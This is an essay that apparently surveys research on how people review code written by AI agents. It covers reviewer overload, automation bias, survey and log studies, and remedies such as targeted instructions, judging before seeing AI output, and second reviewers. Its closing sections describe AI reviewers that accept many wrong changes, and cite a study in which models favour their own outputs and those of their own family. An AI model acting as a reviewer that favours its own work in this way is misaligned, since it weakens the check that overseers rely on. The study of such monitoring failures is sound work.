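The largest body of evidence comes from open-source projects that adopted AI reviewers on their own. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. When an AI agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added a single short comment. In one example, the project merged a bug fix after an agent summarised it and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

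That reviewer openly approved a fix without having seen the problem it was meant to solve. But a short reply can also follow a careful reading, and projects may give agents the changes that need the least discussion. Zhong and colleagues found more warning signs of poor review when AI took part, but mainly because they counted it as a risk when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs the same AI tool on every change will meet that definition no matter how carefully its human reviewers read the code.

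## Observed developers, project records and surveys

Experiments lack the backlogs, deadlines and customers of ordinary code review. To study review under those conditions, researchers have watched developers at work, analysed project records and asked reviewers about their experience. Almost none of this evidence includes a count of the faults present, so researchers cannot use it to calculate a detection rate.

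### Watching developers use AI

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professionals program for an hour each. The developers brought their own projects, used whichever AI tools they liked, most often ChatGPT, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as running a program, writing a prompt or pasting in a suggestion. Of these, 808 involved an AI tool.

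Two researchers judged whether each action was biased by comparing what the developer did and said with a list of 15 kinds of bias, then discussed their labels until they agreed. They had no independent standard for what an unbiased developer would have done. Their agreement after discussion also doesn't show how often two people would have chosen the same label on their own.

The labels depend heavily on the motives the researchers inferred. One developer didn't want to deal with HTML, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete Python solution and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he pasted in code from another tool until a version ran without errors, seven minutes after he started. The researchers called this "suggester preference", a category that includes automation bias. Another developer pasted in styling code that he wasn't sure would work, and it broke his page. They called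 that "instant gratification", although both men had pasted in code without checking it. Running code to see what happens can also be an easy way to test it rather than a sign of trust. The researchers also counted some harmless behaviour as bias, such as saying "thank you" to ChatGPT, because it treats a tool as a person.

The study's best-known figure, 56.4%, appears with two different meanings. According to the abstract, interactions with AI account for 56.4% of the biased actions. The counts in the body show that 56.4% is the share of AI-related actions that the researchers judged biased:

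| | Actions | Judged biased | Share judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 808 | 456 | 56.4% |
| Without AI | 1,205 | 527 | 43.7% |
| All | 2,013 | 983 | 48.8% |

AI-related actions made up 456 of the 983 biased ones, or 46.4%, so the abstract is wrong.

The difference between 56.4% and 43.7% is weaker evidence than its tiny p-value suggests. The statistical test treats the 2,013 actions as independent, but they came from 14 people, and one hasty decision could lead to a series of biased actions. The developers also chose when to use AI, and may have used it for tedious or difficult work on which they would have cut corners anyway.

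The researchers labelled 102 of the 808 AI-related actions (12.6%) as suggester preference, the category closest to automation bias. They applied the label for haste, instant gratification, more often, to 156 actions (19.3%).

Zhou and colleagues also found that the developers later undid 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and about 29% of the others, so the bias label hardly predicted which actions would be undone. But people don't undo mistakes they haven't noticed, so these figures don't measure how many faults the developers missed.

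In an earlier study of developers working without language models, Chattopadhyay and colleagues judged 45.7% of actions biased. Zhou and colleagues, using the same list of ten biases, judged 47.1% biased. The comparison is rough, and the two teams may have applied the list differently, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that AI made developers much more biased overall. The participants were also deciding what to put into their own code, whereas a reviewer judges a change that someone else has submitted.

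### Security problems that nobody mentioned

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, came closer to measuring missed faults. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, and 14 of them then did a coding task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could add a feature for editing user profiles, start a new project or repair an upload function that mixed up users' files. The instructions did not mention security, and only two of the 14 caught a security problem.

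One engineer read the code and saw that the AI's profile feature took the user's identity from the incoming request, which the sender controls, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. The other engineer found a problem only after finishing the repair, by asking the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI raised the risk of attacks that overload a service with traffic, which the engineer admitted not having considered.

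Two out of 14 is low, but it isn't clearly lower than for code written by people. In the *Less is More* experiment, 3% of reviewers without security instructions found one vulnerability and 21% found the other. Two out of 14 also isn't a detection rate, because the tasks differed and the AI wrote different code for each person. The interview may have made the engineers more alert to security than usual, while the low stakes may have made them less careful. One said he was satisfied with the AI's output in the study but wouldn't be in his job.

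Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Engineers who had just described common vulnerabilities in the interview left security out of their first prompts. The paper mostly says that all 14 participants did this, but in one place it says 12. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show this shift. The researchers also found no link between success and how early in their careers the engineers had begun using AI, but two successes are too few to reveal one.

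An older experiment by Perry and colleagues (2022) did compare developers working with and without an AI assistant. As Bappy and colleagues summarise it, those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistants available in 2022 were much weaker than current ones, so this is mainly of historical interest. The result also reflects both the faults the assistant introduced and the developers' failure to notice them.

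### More code for each reviewer

Project records cover far more people than observation can, but they contain only what the software logs, such as who commented on a change, who approved it and when.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year at the company, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer submitted about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

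Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviews and approves low-risk changes automatically. Developers revert, or undo, these changes a third as often as others, and the changes cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. A risk score and other checks first select the changes RADAR may approve, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents more than 13 times as often as the rest, whoever reviewed them. Comparisons of agent-written and human-written code have the same weakness if projects give agents the safer work.

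He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized software company through 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached it. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Review changed as follows:

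| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month but gave about twice as many approvals without comments as before. This seems to reflect limited time more than growing trust in AI.

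A comparison within the company supports that reading. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to receive a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. If reviewers had trusted AI more than their colleagues, fewer comments and faster merging would be more likely. However, about 90% of pull requests had the label by the end, so the few without it may have been unusual. AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

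The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects. An error like `total > 50` could go unreported for months, and its fix would then fall outside the two-week window.

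### Slower reviews across hundreds of firms

A much larger study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), also found that reviews became slower. It used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for its scientific content. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not. In the August version, which covered 718 firms, adopting AI agents made reviews take longer and draw more comments, and increased the share of code changes that needed revision.

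The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these estimates of what changed after a firm adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Duration of the review once it began | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
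| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Larger changes explain little of the delay. If lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Longer reviews don't necessarily mean that reviewers read more, since slow replies from the author also prolong a review. The rise in comments is better evidence that reviewers did not approve the extra code without examining it.

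Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the increase in code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now argues that reviewers are catching the faults. Pull requests rose by more than a third, but completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A long queue would hold back completed work even if reviewers caught nothing, and bug reports include only the faults that somebody noticed. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay to track their engineering may also be more disciplined than most.

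### Agent-written changes in public projects

Records from public repositories show no consistent difference between how people review agent-written and human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones in every quarter it examined, although the two differed little in size. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Both findings can hold if many agent-written changes get no real discussion and the rest get a lot.

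What a study counts can also create or remove a difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. About 80% of those without signs of AI use were reviewed, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

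An invented example shows how this can happen. One developer merges 90 agent-written changes, 50 of them reviewed, and ten other developers merge one each, eight of them reviewed. The review rate across all 100 changes is 58%, but the average of the 11 developers' individual rates is 78%, close to the 80% for other code. The lower rate comes from one developer's habits, not from a general tendency to review AI-written code less.

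Some projects seem to have become stricter. Afroz and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, studied 294 open-source repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers who face many unsolicited AI-written changes may reject more of them, including sound ones, whereas a company reviewer under pressure to help a colleague meet a target has an incentive to approve changes.

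### Why records cannot identify bias

A quick approval of `total > 50` without comment looks the same in a log whether the reviewer trusted the agent, had twenty other changes waiting or was under pressure from a colleague. A reviewer who read every line but didn't think of an order of exactly 50 euros could leave the same record.

Overload alone could make reviewers miss more faults as AI writes more code. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week to read 24 changes, or 20 minutes for each. If the number of changes doubles, each gets 10 minutes. If a 20-minute review finds half of the faults and a 10-minute review finds a third, the detection rate drops by 17 percentage points even though the reviewer trusts AI no more than before. The drop would be the same if colleagues had written all 48 changes.

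*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which could be mistaken for complacency caused by the agents. But the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to broader changes in software development. This is evidence against agents in a repository as the cause. It doesn't rule out an effect of AI in general, because developers in the comparison group may still have submitted AI-assisted code under their own names.

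Overload can also contribute to the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, because reviewers with long queues may come to rely on an agent whose work they would otherwise have checked. They may also notice something odd and let it pass because explaining it would take too long, much as the people checking emissions figures objected less often when they had to supply a correction.

To separate these causes, a study would have to compare AI-written and human-written changes that the same reviewer handled in the same week, and count the faults present and found in each. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, which removes some of the influence of workload, but they had no count of faults.

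### What reviewers report about their work

Reviewers themselves mostly describe pressure and volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* combines interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey, in July and August 2026, that drew 2,590 usable responses. Three of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth was an intern there. The survey asked how often reviewers had certain experiences and, in a separate question, whether these had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI:

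| Experience | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

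More than half of respondents (56%) also said review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Some 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

These answers are good evidence that reviewers feel overloaded, since people know when they are rushed. But they are poor evidence that bias is rare, because reviewers who trusted an agent too much would probably remember their reviews as adequate, and they cannot report faults they never noticed. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and those with the most trouble keeping up may have been more eager to respond or too busy to.

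Some reviewers say that AI has made them less trusting. One interviewee used to read changes less closely when they came from a colleague known for sound work, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's. In the survey, 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solved the right problem than they did before, and 15% disagreed. Part of that extra effort makes up for work that code authors no longer do. Interviewees described colleagues who submitted code without reading it, one of whom explained that "AI just did this and I left it like that". The person who prompts an agent is in effect its first reviewer, so if that person approves the code unread, the official reviewer is the only human who checks it.

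Interviews can make problems seem more widespread than they are. The researchers chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads, and some interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly. In the much larger survey, 32% said repeated mistakes had become less common and 24% said more common.

Of the respondents who answered questions about using AI to help with reviewing, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. The survey didn't compare these opinions with the faults reviewers found. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the most work were the most likely to seek help.

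Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Both results suit the sponsor. The first also measures confidence, so some of the other 74% may still have understood the code well.

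Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their time. Most did not describe AI authorship in itself as a reason to reject a change. They said they looked for a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. The survey doesn't show whether people apply these criteria when they are busy.

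Some of the criteria concern the presentation of a change more than the code itself, and agents are good at presentation. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived. Respondents to *Level Up!* also reported fewer descriptions that lacked context, even though they spent more time on poorly explained changes. A long description can repeat the code's mistake. If an agent misreads the shop's ticket, it may write `total > 50` and describe the change as "free delivery for orders above 50 euros". A reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree, and would have to check the ticket to see that both are wrong.

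### Failures after a person approved the code

A documented failure can show that a faulty change passed review, which approval rates and surveys cannot. An interviewee in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had entered the codebase. Woodruff mentions another case from Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, in which an engineer blamed AI-generated changes for outages and the company then required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

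Neither account describes what the reviewers checked. The email fault fits the definition of an omission error if the reviewers looked only at the problem the AI was fixing. But side effects outside the changed lines are hard to find in anyone's code, and the team might have missed this one if a colleague had written it. Attributing the miss to automation bias would require evidence that the reviewers could have found the fault with the information they had, and that they skipped a check they would have made on a colleague's work.

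A longer list of such cases would still need a comparison with human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by the end. AI-written changes would therefore cause roughly nine in ten failures there even if they were no riskier than other changes and reviewers read them just as carefully.

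## Experiments on reducing missed errors

The experiments with planted vulnerabilities suggest that reviewers miss many faults because they don't think to look for them. A simple remedy is to tell them what to look for. *Less is More* tested this remedy and whether adding a checklist helps further. All 150 developers reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which contained the logged password and MD5, the outdated method of scrambling passwords. The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another read a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues and a definition of a vulnerability. The last two groups read the same text and also worked through a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with seven, all of which applied to the change.

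| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper, instructed developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both faults, the three instructed groups made 127 of 234 possible detections (54%) and the uninstructed group made 8 of 66 (12%). The detection rate was therefore about 4.5 times as high with instructions, which is still a very large effect for a few sentences of text.

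Neither checklist significantly improved on the instructions alone, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. For MD5, a rough 95% interval for the short checklist runs from 13 percentage points worse than instructions alone to 28 points better. No group had a checklist without the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a checklist would do for reviewers who weren't already thinking about security.

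Some developers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One developer noticed the use of MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

The researchers had removed other problems from the code, so the experiment couldn't show whether developers who concentrated on security overlooked ordinary bugs. There is some reason to suspect that they do. In their earlier experiment, Braz and colleagues warned reviewers about a vulnerability, and nobody reported the ordinary corner-case bug on the second reading.

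### Why general advice does less

General advice to be careful or think more broadly has had weaker effects. Warning people about anchoring did not reliably reduce it, and the students in Skitka's study made about as many errors when every message told them to verify it as they did without that instruction. Asking people to imagine what the opposite internet search would have found helped more, but they still leaned towards the side they had read about.

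One likely reason for the difference is that naming a type of fault brings particular checks to mind. A developer looking for security problems can ask where the password goes and who can read the log, while someone who has only resolved to be careful has no new checks in mind. In the shop's case, "try the values at each boundary" would probably lead a reviewer to test an order of exactly 50 euros, whereas "consider other possibilities" would not indicate which ones to consider.

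The experiment with an earlier reviewer's comment fits this explanation. The comment helped with null inputs, which developers knew how to check but normally didn't, and added little for corner cases, which they already looked for. Reminders seem to work best for checks that reviewers know how to make but would otherwise skip. This may also be why the checklists added so little, since the instructions had already reminded developers about security and developers couldn't learn which scrambling methods are safe from a question about them.

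Another explanation is that the instructions led reviewers to expect a problem. People search longer when they expect to find something, and "we are interested in security issues" is a strong hint when it comes from researchers running an experiment. If a project printed the same sentence above every pull request, and most had no vulnerabilities, the effect might fade within weeks. *Less is More* can't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could test them by telling one group that the code contains a serious fault, without naming its type, and telling another to look for security problems.

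The comparison between specific instructions and general advice also involves very different tasks, since the weaker results for general advice come from numerical estimates, simulated flights and internet searches. A project can reasonably prefer specific instructions, but none of these studies gave both kinds of advice to people reviewing the same code.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

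Reviewers who decide what the code should do before reading it can compare their own answer with the one in the diff. Researchers class this as a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think it through. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the example of requiring an alternative hypothesis before a doctor accepts a diagnosis.

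*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and suggested swaps, with an explanation. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another. The overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph, so participants could have caught the mistake by looking.

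Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs worked as follows:

- participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear
- participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

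| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs chose correctly about three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing designs therefore removed less than half of the harm that bad suggestions caused.

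The forcing designs also made no difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its suggestion at once were correct, compared with about 67% in the forcing designs. That small loss, which may be due to chance, cancelled out the larger gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. If the AI erred only once in twenty questions, the same gain and loss would lower overall accuracy. A software project might still accept lower overall accuracy in order to miss fewer faults, if a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary objection.

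The experiment supports forcing designs in general more strongly than it supports judging first, because the three designs did not differ significantly from each other and the percentages above combine them. Judging first also has support from separate research described by Columbia DBMI, where physicians and laypeople deferred less to an AI when they formed their own judgement first.

#### Costs in time and satisfaction

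A 30-second wait is long for a task like this, because the whole study, with 26 questions and several questionnaires, took 15 minutes on average, or less than 35 seconds per question. Deciding first may mean making the decision twice.

Buçinca and colleagues state in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. They liked and trusted the designs slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. Stronger evidence comes from a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. However, some people may have liked the system less because they had noticed its mistakes.

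The researchers also concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others to give the complete answer, which included the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the score of those who enjoy effortful thinking rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to about 6%. Both groups gained about the same on picking the ingredient alone.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of the three forcing designs reduced bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that reasoning, a review tool could help by showing the ticket's "50 euros or more" beside `total > 50`, so the reviewer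 can compare them in a few seconds.

Forcing can also lose its effect as it becomes routine. A reviewer who has twenty changes waiting and is asked to "list two possible problems" may well type "none" and "n/a". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a mandatory step may raise the average in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It also points out that adding a mandatory step when the deadline is already impossible may leave reviewers less time to think about the riskiest changes.

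#### What judging first could mean for code

In its fullest form, judging first would mean writing the function before reading the agent's version, which would use up most of the time the agent had saved. A cheaper version is to read only the ticket and write down a few inputs with their expected results:

```
49.99  ->  4.90
50.00  ->  0
50.01  ->  0
```

A reviewer who then opens the diff already has a case that `total > 50` handles incorrectly. Making the list takes a minute or two, and the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the code. But the list would not lead the reviewer to the faulty refund routine unless they also asked which other parts of the shop's code depend on the delivery fee.

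A project could also hide an AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has finished a first pass. This would address the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues observed among people who started from a machine's review. Hiding AI output is practical, since Maddila and colleagues collapsed the AI's patches on reviewers' screens at Meta, but they measured only how long reviews took. That either step would reduce missed faults in code is an inference from experiments on decisions about meals and medical care.

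### Reading the tests first

Some developers recommend reading a change's tests before its main code, because tests describe in fewer lines what the code should do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) compared this order with two others. In more than 150 reviews, 92 developers looked for bugs and maintainability issues that the researchers had placed in two changes to a version of the game Pac-Man. Some saw the tests first, some the main code first, and some only the main code. Those who had both could switch between them at any time.

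| | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | not applicable |
| Maintainability issues found in the tests | 18% | 13% | not applicable |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Developers who read the tests first found a share of the test bugs more than twice as large as the other developers did, but less than half as large a share of the maintainability issues in the main code. The other differences were not statistically significant. The paper describes the chances of finding test bugs as almost 250% higher, but this is a change in odds, and the model's coefficient gives an increase of about 225%.

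The order thus changed where people found problems more than how many bugs they found in the main code. Similarly, reviewers were more likely to find a corner-case bug when its file came first. Seeing the tests at all had no clear benefit for reviewing the main code, since developers who never saw them found 28% of its bugs.

Finding faulty tests is still worthwhile, particularly when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. If the agent misread the ticket, it might add this check:

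```
assert delivery_fee(50) == 4.90
```

The test passes because the code contains the same mistake. A reviewer who compares the test with the ticket would see that the expected amount should be zero and that the code is therefore wrong too, but one who assumes the test describes the rule correctly would find that the code matches it.

One respondent to the researchers' survey of 103 developers preferred the opposite order, reading the main code and deciding what needed testing before looking at the author's tests. This form of judging first could keep reviewers from assuming that the existing tests cover every corner case, as some developers described doing in the experiment with reviewers' comments. A reviewer could get the benefits of both orders by listing cases from the ticket, then reading the tests, then reading the code, although Spadini and colleagues did not test that sequence.

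Few developers start a review with the tests. In the survey, 5% always did and 13% almost always did, while 40% never or almost never did. Many considered the main code more important, especially when tired or short of time. Others followed the alphabetical order in their review tool. A project could change that order more easily than its reviewers' priorities.

### Tools for biased or tired reviewers

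*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) presents prototype tools meant to reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes) and decision fatigue (the decline in people's judgement after many decisions). Eight people tried the prototypes, three in the early rounds and five experienced developers in the last. The tests measured whether the tools were easy to use, not whether they reduced bias or the number of faults missed.

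In the early rounds, one form included several empty fields for alternative solutions, to counter reviewers' urge to approve existing code under time pressure. Participants completed the form but gave only one solution, and some felt overwhelmed. Empty fields evidently don't help reviewers think of alternatives, much as general advice doesn't help them think of a missing test case.

Another prototype guided reviewers through a change with comments from the person who wrote it, to keep tired reviewers from skipping files. Every reviewer used the guide and none skipped a change, but the researchers noted that it could bias the reviewers' own comments. If an AI wrote both the code and the guide, the risk would probably be greater for faults the guide didn't cover. For example, an agent that overlooked the refund routine when it wrote the code would have no reason to include it in the guide.

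Participants rarely used a button for asking an expert, because they thought they were experienced enough or didn't want to bother a senior colleague. Jetzen and colleagues also proposed limiting the number of reviews per person and reminding reviewers to stop when a review takes too long. These ideas address overload directly, but a limit on reviews helps only if someone else has time for the rest or the project accepts fewer changes.

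Another approach is to expose people to faults regularly so that they stay alert. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom project in which the system deliberately put small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students would inspect, test and repair it. In principle, this could counter the tendency to miss rare targets. The researchers analysed 2,636 student sessions to study how students responded to buggy code and what they felt they had learned, but they did not test whether such practice reduces missed faults later. A company that planted bugs in real changes would also have to make sure it removed every one.

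### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

The remedies so far try to improve one person's review. Adding a second reviewer can help even if nobody improves, but how much it helps depends on whether the two people miss different faults. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 10% are faulty. Reviewers approve all the sound changes. The share of approved changes that are faulty is then:

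```
faulty share = f × m1 × m2 / (1 − f + f × m1 × m2)

f    share of submitted changes that are faulty
m1   share of the faulty changes that the first reviewer misses
m2   share of those that the second reviewer also misses
```

A first reviewer who catches half of the faulty changes misses 50. The result then depends on the second reviewer:

| Second reviewer | Faulty changes approved | Share of approved changes |
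|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| Catches half of what the first missed | 25 of 925 | 2.7% |
| Catches a tenth of what the first missed | 45 of 945 | 4.8% |

Two reviewers who are equally good alone could differ in how much they add to a first reviewer. If each catches 50 of the 100 faulty changes, they differ only in how many of those the first reviewer also caught. The less useful one catches 45 of the same faults and only five new ones.

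Two reviewers can miss many of the same faults even if they never see each other's comments, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and any reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer catches half of the faults on average. The first misses about five easy faults and 45 hard ones, and the second finds about nine of these. About 41 faulty changes get through, or 4.4% of those approved. This is much closer to the result if both reviewers caught exactly the same faults than to the result if their misses were independent.

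In the experiments without AI, 82% of reviewers of one short Java change found the corner-case bug, but only 12% found the null bug. A second reviewer of the same kind would usually find the corner-case bug again and miss the null bug.

Giving the second reviewer a different task could therefore catch more faults than adding another general review. If the second reviewer had the opposite strengths, with a 10% chance of finding the easy faults and a 90% chance of finding the hard ones, only about nine faulty changes would get through, or 1.0%. Real reviewers won't differ so neatly, but *Less is More* suggests that asking reviewers to look for security problems can raise the share who find a fault from 3% to nearly half. A team that already requires two approvals could ask one reviewer to compare the code with the ticket and the other to look for security problems.

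The benefit could shrink further if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's approval and assumes that a colleague has done the checking. Skitka's pairs, who shared responsibility for monitoring the instruments, made as many errors as students flying alone.

### AI as a second reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and costs little. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Anthropic models, the most expensive of which, Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of about nine cents per review. Each model reviewed the same 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites, at three effort settings, and could read the repository and run its own tests. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but by the researchers' corrected labels 55 were wrong, most of them because they failed a stricter set of tests.

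| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Over all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. Most rejections of wrong changes identified the defect that the failing test checked for, so they were not random. The miss rates were high partly because the researchers chose changes that had passed the original tests, which filtered out the more obvious failures. Opus at high effort caught 55% of the wrong changes that the original tests had missed, which would make it a useful addition to a test suite.

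The labels are uncertain, however. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way, though the high acceptance rates do not reflect well on the tool.

The experiment doesn't show how well an AI catches the faults that human reviewers miss, because no person reviewed the changes. An AI and a person could have quite different weaknesses, so they could work well together. For example, an AI may flag MD5 as unsafe when the human reviewer doesn't know that it is, while the human may know what the shop promised its customers.

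#### When an AI wrote the code too

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* tested four models from three families on five bugs that required domain knowledge, without giving them a specification. Detection rates again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A reviewer from a different family than the model that wrote the code may therefore find bugs that one from the same family misses, though five bugs are too few to show how often. But no model can check code against a requirement it hasn't been given. If the reviewer gets the agent's description, "free delivery for orders above 50 euros", but not the ticket, it has no basis for rejecting `total > 50`.

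Models may also rate their own work too highly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after researchers accounted for quality.

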